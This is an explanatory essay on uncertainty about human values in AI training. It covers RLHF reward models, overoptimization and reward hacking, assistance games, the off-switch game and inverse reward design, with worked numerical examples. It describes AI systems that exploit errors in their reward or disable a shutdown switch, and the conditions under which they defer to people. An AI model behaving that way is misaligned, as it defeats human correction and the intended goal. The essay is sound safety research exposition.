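# Uncertainty about human values versus a single learned reward model

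## What a reward model is and what it means to be uncertain about one

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system when nobody can write down exactly what a good output is. People compare outputs, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the AI to produce outputs that the network scores highly. This network, the *reward model*, is a learned guess at a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome or response a number, with higher meaning better. Developers usually fit one reward model and then train the AI on its scores as though the guess were right.

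Another school of AI safety research thinks this discards something important, the AI's uncertainty about human values. Its central model is the assistance game, in which a human and an AI share a reward function that only the human knows at the start, so the AI has to act while unsure what the human wants. A third group keeps RLHF but measures the reward model's uncertainty, usually by training several reward models and looking at where their scores differ.

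### One comparison, followed through RLHF

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the whole process for InstructGPT, OpenAI's fine-tuned version of the language model GPT-3, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses, and each ranking gave a set of pairwise comparisons (36 for nine responses). In one such comparison, a contractor might rank response A above response B for some prompt $x$.

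There is no number in that judgement yet. The number comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, which assumes that every response has a score $r$ and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one to the other:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer A 73% of the time. The prediction is 88% for a gap of 2, 95% for a gap of 3, and 50% for a gap of zero. Because only the gap matters, scores of 103 and 102 give the same prediction as 3 and 2. This let Ouyang and colleagues shift their scores so that the answers written by contractors averaged zero.

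The preference that a gap of 1 predicts also depends on how consistent the raters are. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) make this explicit in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* by dividing the gap by a noise scale before applying $\sigma$. With a noise scale of 2, a gap of 1 predicts only a 62% preference.

The next step is to find scores that match the labels. Write $y_w$ for the response that the rater preferred and $y_l$ for the one that lost. The Bradley–Terry loss is

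$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

With A one point above B, the loss on our comparison is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the rater had chosen B, the loss would have been about 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. Minimizing this loss over the whole dataset is maximum likelihood estimation, which selects the network weights that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is about 1. If the only label for the pair is a single vote for A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the gap is limited by the rest of the data, the limits of the network and when the developers stop training.

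InstructGPT's reward model was a 6-billion-parameter copy of the fine-tuned language model, with the last layer removed and a single number as its output. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert lists what goes into that number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, plus the annotator's psychology, culture and the interface they use.

Then comes the training of the *policy*, which is the language model itself, seen as a rule $\pi$ that assigns probabilities to responses. The standard objective is

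$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term rewards high scores. The second is the *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy's response probabilities move away from those of a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the language model as it stood before this stage. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on.

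The size of $\beta$ strongly affects how often the policy produces the higher-scoring response. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often and A scores one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy under this objective produces A 73% of the time, which happens to match the split among raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, it produces A more than 99.9% of the time, even though the evidence for A is the same and only a moderate majority of raters prefer it.

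Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In *best-of-n*, they sample $n$ responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. This also moves the output away from the reference policy, by a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for $n = 16$.

### What one fitted network leaves out

If the more accurate response in a dataset is always also the longer one, a network that scores accuracy and a network that scores length both fit the labels perfectly. They give very different scores to a response that is long and wrong, and the labels provide no reason to prefer either network. Maximum likelihood still returns one of the two, and which one depends on accidents such as the random starting weights.

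Real reward models behave in much this way. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each of them five times on the same preference data, again changing only the seed. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the 25 reward models built from a 770-million-parameter network averaged 69.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, so they were interchangeable by the usual test. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of the same sixteen responses, their choices differed more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue. Some of those responses may have been nearly equal in quality, so the rate of disagreement measures how loosely the preference labels determine the top choice more than how bad that choice is.

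*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports a similar result for raw scores. When ten reward models trained on the same data scored identical responses, the variance of their scores ranged from 3 to 14. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, and a 2-point gap predicts an 88% preference. Part of this spread could be harmless, because adding a constant to every score for a given prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out. Two models can therefore differ by such a constant and still agree on every comparison. For this reason, the 2025 paper also examines the variance of the gap between the accepted and rejected responses' scores, where the constant cancels.

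### Point estimates and posteriors

One best-fitting reward function, used as if it were correct, is a *point estimate*. The alternative is to keep every reward function that the data have not ruled out and to weight each by how plausible it is. This is a *posterior over rewards*, a probability distribution over reward functions, and Bayes' rule defines it:

$$P(r \mid D) \;\propto\; P(D \mid r)\, P(r)$$

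Here $D$ is the set of comparisons, $P(r)$ is the prior (how plausible each reward function was before any labels), and $P(D \mid r)$ is the same Bradley–Terry probability that maximum likelihood uses. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) applies the rule to a person's comparisons of robot trajectories, starting from a uniform prior and updating after each answer.

Suppose there are only two candidate reward functions, one that scores A a point above B and one that scores B a point above A, and both start out equally plausible. After one rater prefers A, the posterior is 73% on the first candidate and 27% on the second. After a second rater also prefers A, it is 88% and 12%. Maximum likelihood selects the first candidate after each vote, and its result doesn't include the probability remaining on the second. The contrast is starker in the example of length and accuracy,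 because the posterior would stay at 50–50 through any number of labels of the old kind. Only comparisons between a long, wrong response and a short, right one would shift it.

A posterior holds more information than a point estimate, but almost everyone fits a point estimate, mostly because it takes less computation. Computing the posterior exactly means summing over all possible reward functions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) notes that this is often intractable, so researchers either approximate the posterior or use the maximum-likelihood estimate. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) found a fast approximation for Atari games. They froze all of the reward network except its last layer, which makes the reward a weighted sum of fixed features, and could then draw 100,000 samples from the posterior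 over those weights in five minutes on a laptop. However, if the frozen features miss something that matters to people, no sample from the posterior will contain it. Language-model practice has largely stayed with the point estimate, and *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for putting error bars on reward models, still describes the standard RLHF framework as one that makes pointwise predictions and neglects uncertainty.

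### Two kinds of not knowing

A reward model may predict a 50% preference between two responses because raters are evenly split, or because it has learned nothing relevant to the comparison and its two scores happen to be equal.

Statisticians and machine learning researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of data, so more data would reduce it. If a reward model trained only on English chat has to score answers to legal questions in Welsh, a few thousand labels on such answers would help. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is variation in the labels, which more data of the same kind would not remove. Lambert shows his students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better. Ten thousand votes would measure the split precisely, but we still couldn't be sure which poem the next voter would choose. Ouyang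 and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so ordinary RLHF data contains plenty of this variation.

The line between the two depends on what one chooses to measure. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues that what counts as reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge. If some people reliably like rhyme and the dataset recorded who each voter was, part of the split over the goldfish would be predictable.

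A posterior over rewards represents epistemic uncertainty. The Bradley–Terry probability represents aleatoric uncertainty, since it lets raters disagree even when the scores are exactly right. Both concern what raters will say. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to any broader notion of "human values". *Value uncertainty*, meaning uncertainty about what people want or ought to want, could remain large even after every question about the raters has been answered.

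### What goes wrong when a policy trains against the guess

Errors in a reward model matter because training favors outputs that score high, and some scores are high by mistake. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) cites Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a school that pays its teachers by test results may find them drilling students on old test papers.

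For reward models, the corresponding failure is *overoptimization*, training or selection that keeps raising the reward model's score while true quality stalls or falls. Many researchers call it reward hacking. Stiennon and colleagues observed it when they trained a series of summarizing policies against one reward model, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences. In the same paper, when an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time. The largest reward model tested this way scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, so a policy could gain some reward from that model just by writing longer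 summaries.

Asking people to judge every policy at every stage of training is expensive, so most experiments use a *gold reward model*, a larger reward model that stands in for true human judgement. Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold model and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model. Aouad and colleagues repeat the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The arrangement is sensible and lets researchers compute "true quality" thousands of times, but that quality is still another network's score. If the gold model overrates long answers, a policy that learns to ramble will still score well.

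### The two promises

Advocates of uncertainty claim that it has two benefits. The first is deference. An AI that is unsure which reward function is correct, and that can learn about it from a human, will leave decisions to that human by asking, waiting or accepting correction, whereas an AI with a point estimate would go ahead. The second is that the AI will not exploit errors in its objective. It would treat the objective as fallible evidence of what people want, and so treat a very high score for a very strange response as a reason to doubt the score. An AI could provide one benefit without the other. For example, a summarizer that penalizes every response with an uncertain score might avoid the worst of overoptimization without ever asking anyone a question.

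## The case that an AI unsure of its objective will defer to people

The argument for deference comes mainly from Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, who worked together at the University of California, Berkeley. They begin by criticizing how computer scientists usually think of AI, which Russell calls the standard model. In this model, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can, which is safe only if the objective is correct. In one textbook example, a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt, so its best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again.

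Russell proposed a replacement in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, a review of the first four years of his Center for Human-Compatible AI, restated its three principles:

1. The machine's objective is to help humans bring about the future they prefer.
2. The machine is explicitly uncertain about what humans prefer.
3. Human behavior provides evidence about those preferences.

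A machine built this way still has one fixed goal, which is to do well by people, but it doesn't know everything that goal requires and keeps learning while it runs. Russell expects such machines to act cautiously, defer to people and let people switch them off. He adds that they are provably beneficial under some conditions. The four researchers worked out the mathematics behind these claims in two papers, one on how a human and an AI can share a goal that only the human knows, and one on the off switch.

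### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL), formally defined what is now called an assistance game. The name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers the reward function that would explain the behavior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with using that method alone. First, a robot that watches a person get coffee every morning will learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have it. Second, the method assumes that the person behaves as if nobody were watching, but someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot less than someone who explains the steps and shows it where to find the spare supplies.

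Their game has two players, a human H and an AI (or robot) R:

$$M = \big\langle S,\ \{A^H, A^R\},\ T,\ \{\Theta, R\},\ P_0,\ \gamma \big\rangle$$

- $S$ is the set of possible states of the world.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and to the AI.
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability that the world moves to state $s'$ after both have acted in state $s$.
- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters. Each parameter $\theta$ picks out one reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$.
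- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is the prior, a probability distribution over the starting state and $\theta$.
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The game begins with a starting state and a value of $\theta$ drawn at random from the prior. The human sees $\theta$, but the AI knows only the prior. At each step, both players see the current state, choose an action, and then see each other's action. Both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, but the AI cannot observe its size.

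The human teaches and the AI learns because they share a reward, though this definition requires neither behavior. An AI that knows more about $\theta$ will earn more reward for the human, so both gain when the human reveals information about $\theta$ and the AI learns from it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a human and a robot who make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so that staples are slightly better. If the human thought only about her own output, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot responds with 50 of each, worth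 50.

In the best solution to this game, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A human working alone would have a reason to do so only at exactly 0.5. The robot has to understand that she may be choosing her actions partly for its benefit, or it would draw the wrong conclusion from them.

In a simulation from the same paper, a demonstrator steered a robot around a grid before the robot had to navigate alone. One demonstrator headed for the most rewarding spot and stayed there, while another chose a route that would reveal more of the reward function. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot came closer to the best possible performance after the more revealing routes. Both demonstrators were algorithms, so the simulation is evidence of what good teaching would achieve but doesn't test whether people teach that way.

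### How the AI keeps track of what it doesn't know

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the best pair of strategies by converting the game into a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a decision problem in which one agent acts step by step without seeing everything relevant. The agent keeps a belief, meaning a probability distribution over whatever is hidden, and updates it after each observation. It values an action both for its direct effects and for what it will reveal. Similarly, a doctor treating an undiagnosed illness may order a blood test first because the result will help in choosing a treatment.

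An assistance game has two decision-makers, but adding a coordinator converts it into a problem with one. The coordinator sees everything that both players can see but does not know $\theta$. At each step it gives the AI an action and gives the human a rule that specifies an action for every possible $\theta$. The coordinator is then the only decision-maker, and the only information hidden from it is $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that solving this problem gives the best joint strategy for the original game.

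The proof has a useful consequence. The AI can act optimally if it knows just two things, the current state of the world and its own belief about $\theta$. It can forget the rest of the history, because everything relevant is already in the belief. That belief is a posterior over rewards, and the AI keeps updating it for as long as the human is there to observe. (If the human leaves and the AI can learn nothing more, its best policy is to act on the average of its belief.)

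Computation is a serious obstacle. With five possible human actions and ten possible values of $\theta$, the coordinator must choose among $5^{10}$ rules for the human, nearly ten million, at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update for Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the human already has full information. Their method also works without assuming the human is rational. In later theoretical work, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version of the game that the players repeat many times.

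The coordinator is also hypothetical. It requires programming a human to follow a rule agreed in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "clearly infeasible in reality". Their solution gives the best that the two players could do with perfect coordination, but a real person and a real AI would have to develop compatible habits.

### Act, wait or switch off

A machine that learns from people might still refuse to let them turn it off. Most goals give a machine a reason to refuse, even without a survival instinct, because it can't achieve them once it is off. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adjusting the machine's utility function so that it would lose no utility by being shut down. The best they could get was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off.

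Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for something stronger, a positive reason for the machine to leave its switch alone. In their game the AI is considering one action. The action is worth $U$ to the human, and $U$ may be negative. The human knows $U$, and the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI has three moves. It can act immediately and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the switch. It can propose the action and wait. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero. The human's payoff, which is also the AI's payoff, is as follows:

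| The AI's move | The human presses the switch | The human lets the AI proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | $U$ | $U$ |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the human is rational, in the sense that she allows the action if $U$ is zero or more and presses the switch if $U$ is negative. If the AI acts immediately, it can expect $\mathbb{E}[U]$, the average of $U$ under its beliefs. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it waits, it gets $U$ when $U$ is positive and 0 when $U$ is negative, which is the larger of the two every time. The expected value of waiting is therefore $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. The AI's incentive to wait is the difference between this and the better of the other moves:

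$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

$\Delta$ can't be negative. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as both $U$ and 0, so its average is at least as large as the value of acting or switching off. Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, which is the first part of Theorem 1 in *The Off-Switch Game*. The second part is that if the AI gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, $\Delta$ is strictly positive and waiting is the only best move.

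For example, suppose the AI believes that $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts, it expects $6 - 4 = 2$. If it waits, the human will allow the good action and block the bad one, so it expects 6. $\Delta$ is 4, the expected harm that the human would prevent (a 40% chance of losing 10). An AI with the same beliefs but no knowledge of how the human chooses would expect 2 from acting and might go ahead.

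The size of the incentive depends on how uncertain the AI is. Suppose its belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean 1. With a standard deviation of 2, it assigns about a 31% chance to the action being harmful, and $\Delta$ is about 0.40. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of harm is about 2% and $\Delta$ is about 0.004. Reducing the standard deviation to a quarter of its original value, with the mean unchanged, therefore shrinks the incentive by a factor of more than 90. Theorem 1 guarantees that the incentive is positive in both cases, but not that it is large enough to matter much.

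### Why the human's choice matters

The switch is useful to the AI because the human presses it in the right cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare her with lightning, which could cut the AI's power regardless of what it was about to do. If lightning had a 50% chance of doing this while the AI waited, then waiting in the ±10 example would be worth 1, half the value of acting, and the AI would do better to protect itself. A rational human interrupts the AI only when its action would do harm, so an AI that aims at her welfare has no reason to stop her.

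The result is a version of the standard decision-theory theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of the best available choice. Here the AI learns from the human's decision whether $U$ is positive or negative. The result holds even for an AI that is 99% sure the action is good, because waiting avoids a mistake if the AI is wrong, with no loss of value if it is right.

An AI that puts all its probability on one value of $U$ no longer has that reason to defer. In that case $\Delta$ is zero, because a perfectly rational human would make the same choice the AI would have made. The AI is indifferent between waiting and the best alternative, and any chance that she might err would make it stop waiting. In RLHF, an agent that planned as though one reward model's scores were certainly correct would likewise expect no benefit from letting a person overrule it.

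The uncertainty can also be about facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an AI that knew the human's utility function perfectly could still choose an action that she knows to be disastrous, because it lacks some fact that she has. A cooking robot might be certain that its owner likes mushrooms but unsure whether these mushrooms are poisonous. The formula for $\Delta$ is the same for both kinds of uncertainty. An AI could therefore defer a great deal while having little doubt about what people want, as long as it thought that they knew more about the situation.

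### Questions and delays as parts of a plan

The off-switch game allows one proposal and one answer. Useful help usually takes longer and gives the AI chances to ask questions, wait and change course. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Shah and colleagues (2020) argued that an AI in an assistance game would take these chances without being programmed to. Rohin Shah, who did his PhD at Russell's center, explained the argument on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL.

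He contrasts two designs, reward learning and assistance. In reward learning, one module infers what people want and passes the result to a second module, which acts on it. If the result is a probability distribution over reward functions, the second module maximizes expected reward under that distribution. In assistance, a single process does both. It treats $\theta$ as an unknown fact about the human and collects information about $\theta$ when that would help it act.

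Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't answer questions. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. If these are equally likely, a robot that guesses will be right a third of the time. All three pies have the same crust, so an assistive robot can make the crust now, ask Alice which filling she wants when she gets home, and then finish the pie. That plan depends on an answer the robot doesn't have yet. The two-module design can't produce it, because its acting module can't ask questions and its learning module can't control when the crust gets made.

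A robot that both learns the reward function and plans its actions can also ask better questions. A robot whose only task is to learn the reward function might reasonably ask Alice what time she likes to eat. It might also ask what color she would paint her house and where she would hide if Martians invaded, since these are all facts about her preferences. A robot that is also planning its day can tell that the Martian question is unlikely to affect what it does, so it can postpone asking until an invasion seems more likely.

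The robot can also learn without asking anything. Shah describes an assistive robot that is loading the dishwasher when it notices someone collecting ingredients for a pie, so it gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater. It helps during the current baking session, whereas a reward-learning robot could watch one complete session and help with the next.

Shah and colleagues also proved that assistance and reward learning are equivalent if all communication takes place before the AI starts to act. The advantage of assistance therefore comes from information that arrives while the AI is working, and a posterior over rewards that the AI can never update again would not produce these behaviors. Ordinary RLHF resembles this arrangement, with communication first and action afterward.

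Still, Shah distinguishes how developers train an AI from what the trained AI does. His argument doesn't rule out using human feedback to train a system that asks good questions. Later advocates of assistance games have criticized RLHF more strongly. For instance, *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents assistance games as a way to avoid RLHF's drawbacks by accounting for interaction and uncertainty about the user's goal.

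### What the argument assumes

The proof of Theorem 1 takes only a few lines, and the result depends mostly on the assumptions in the set-up. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stipulate that the AI's goal is to maximize the human's utility. Their game doesn't cover how a developer would train a neural network to have that goal, or whether the network would calculate expected values correctly. Shah concedes a similar limit in his own paper, which compares mathematically optimal agents without addressing how to build them.

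The human needs to have something like a utility function and to know what the proposed action is worth to her. Theorem 1 also requires her to choose correctly every time, and an AI that expects enough mistakes from her may do better by ignoring her. She also needs to know what she is approving. In the game, the AI tells her which action it has in mind and, if she agrees, does exactly that.

Whether the AI defers depends on its beliefs as much as on the human's judgement. It has to treat her choice as evidence about $U$ and leave some probability on being wrong. Russell acknowledges that an AI with a bad prior could become wrongly convinced that it knew human preferences perfectly, and then resist shutdown. He and his staff credit the off-switch paper with having "taken a bite out of" the problem.

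Waiting doesn't reduce the payoff in the table, so a small incentive is enough to make the AI defer. In practice, waiting often does some harm. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.5, a delay that lowered the human's payoff by 0.01 would outweigh the 0.004 that the AI gained by consulting her.

The human's decision about the switch is the AI's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. If the AI could learn about $U$ another way, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself whether to act.

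## The case that treating a stated objective as evidence avoids Goodhart failures

In the off-switch game, the AI learns what a person wants from whether she presses the switch. A designer who writes down a reward function also reveals something about what she wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that a robot should treat the function as evidence about her goal, whereas most robots treat it as the goal itself. This argument supports the second promise, that an AI unsure of its objective will not exploit the errors in it.

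"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass lawns, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. She doesn't think to mention lava. If the robot later comes across lava and takes her reward function literally, it may drive straight in.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the function Alice wrote a *proxy* for her true reward function. They assume she chose it because it led to good driving in the places she had in mind. That makes it good evidence of how she values dirt and grass but almost no evidence of how she values lava, because a function with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same driving in her tests. They compare this to how people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red will usually infer that some are not,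 because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Alice had no such reason to mention lava, so the robot can't infer anything from her silence.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) built a design method on the same premise in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Designers write a separate reward function for each environment, and the method treats all of these functions as evidence about one true reward. Ratner and colleagues found this faster and easier than writing a single function for all the environments, particularly when the problem split into simpler parts. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly assumes that the proxy reflects the true reward but is otherwise unrelated to the environment the agent ends up in.

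### From the designer's choice to a posterior

The reward for a route $\xi$ is a weighted sum of its features, $w^\top \phi(\xi)$. The features $\phi$ might count the grass cells the robot crosses, for instance, and the weights $w$ give the value of each feature. Alice writes the proxy weights $\tilde{w}$, while the true weights are $w^*$. Let $\tilde{\phi}$ be the average features of the routes a robot would take if it optimized $\tilde{w}$ in the training environment $\tilde{M}$. The probability that Alice writes $\tilde{w}$ is then

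$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde{\phi}\big)$$

This means that designers tend to choose proxies whose resulting behavior scores well under the true reward. Here $\beta$ measures how reliably they do so (it is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the KL penalty). Suppose Alice chooses between two proxies, one of which produces driving worth one point more to her. She picks the better proxy 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 95% of the time with $\beta = 3$.

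Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over the true weights:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi}\big)}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w), \qquad \tilde{Z}(w) = \int \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde{\phi}_v\big)\, dv$$

The integral covers every proxy $v$ that Alice could have written, and $\tilde{\phi}_v$ is the driving that $v$ would have produced. Without $\tilde{Z}$, a reward function that gave every route an enormous score would look very plausible, because Alice's proxy would do well under it. But any other proxy would also do well under it, and dividing by $\tilde{Z}$ corrects for that.

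This normalizing term is hard to compute because there may be infinitely many possible proxies, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each one to find how it would drive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first uses a finite sample of proxies. In the second, the robot works out how it would drive in training under Alice's proxy, treats this driving as if she had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

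The proxy leaves the value of lava open because the training environment contains no lava. Every possible proxy leads to routes with a lava count of zero, so the lava weight affects neither the numerator nor $\tilde{Z}$ in the formula. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others and allows any value from −10 to +10, the posterior allows the same range.

### Planning for the worst case

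Suppose the direct route to the target crosses one lava cell and is worth 8 points plus whatever lava is worth, while a detour is worth 7. The robot draws three reward functions from its posterior, in which lava is worth −5, 0 and +5. The direct route is then worth 3, 8 or 13, for an average of 8. A robot that maximizes expected reward will therefore drive through the lava, just as it would if it were certain that lava was worth 0.

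Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case over its samples $\{w_i\}$:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

The direct route's worst case is 3 and the detour's is 7, so the robot goes around.

Rohin Shah pointed out in the Alignment Newsletter that the inference alone doesn't produce this result. It makes the robot uncertain about lava, but the expected reward of lava is still 0, and only risk-averse planning keeps the robot away. A risk-averse rule can't do it alone either. If all three samples valued lava at 0, the direct route's worst case would be 8 and the robot would drive in. The method needs both a broad posterior and a risk-averse rule. (The AI in the off-switch game needed no aversion to risk, because it could consult a person.)

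Worst-case planning can also be affected by constants added to the reward functions. Adding 100 to every score under one function doesn't change which route scores highest under it, but it can change which function supplies the worst case. Suppose route A scores 10 under one sampled function and 4 under another, while route B scores 2 and 5. A has the better worst case, 4 against 2. If B's score under each function is subtracted from both routes' scores, B scores 0 under both functions while A scores 8 and −1, so the robot chooses B.

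The planner therefore needs a reference point, something that every sampled function scores equally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three:

- The starting position. The robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure about everything else.
- The average features from training. The robot tries to match the driving Alice would have seen in her tests.
- The other routes on the map. The robot looks for a route that compares well with the alternatives under every sampled function.

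The training features worked best in a preliminary comparison, probably because the training and test maps were similar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the best choice to depend on the situation. They also found that the robot avoided trouble much more reliably if it took the worst case separately at each step. For each type of terrain, it then needed only one suitably pessimistic sample, whereas taking the worst case over a whole route required a single sample that was pessimistic about every type at once.

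### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured the fraction of runs in which their robot touched lava, and did the same for a robot that took the proxy literally.

In the simplest version, each type of terrain, including lava, had its own feature. A second version modeled reward hacking with two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test map, one sensor read lava as a target and the other read it as grass, so a robot that took its stated reward literally might head for the lava. The uncertain robot had no evidence favoring either sensor, and its worst-case rule sent it to a target that both sensors detected.

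The sensors are like the earlier dataset in which accurate responses were always longer. If one network scores accuracy and another scores length, a worst-case rule would reject a long, wrong response because the accuracy network would rate it low, but it would also reject a short, correct one.

The harder versions had no lava feature. The robot saw each cell as 50 numbers, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The intended proxy gave a reward of +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The designer either fitted a linear reward predictor to 1,000 examples of the safe terrains or trained a classifier and assigned rewards to its categories.

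The uncertain robot reliably avoided lava in the simple versions and did about as well with the linear predictor. The classifier version was much harder for every method. A classifier whose only categories are dirt, grass and target has to label lava as one of them, and there was a good chance it would label at least one lava cell a target.

Counting lava contacts measures little besides caution, since a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The experiments also simulated the designer, using a simple model of her mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward function. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, a linear function of those values probably couldn't express what the designer wanted.

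### What happens to the things a proxy omits

Lava was new to the robot, but a proxy can also fail in a familiar environment if it omits something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world where a person cares about $L$ attributes but the robot's objective includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. Resources are limited, so the robot eventually has to reduce some attributes to increase others.

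Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and her utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, and the designer puts only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system begins with plenty of diversity and well-being:

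| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point for the designer | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Best point for the proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy benefits the designer at first. But the proxy is still rising when her utility peaks, so the system keeps optimizing and leaves her worse off than when it started.

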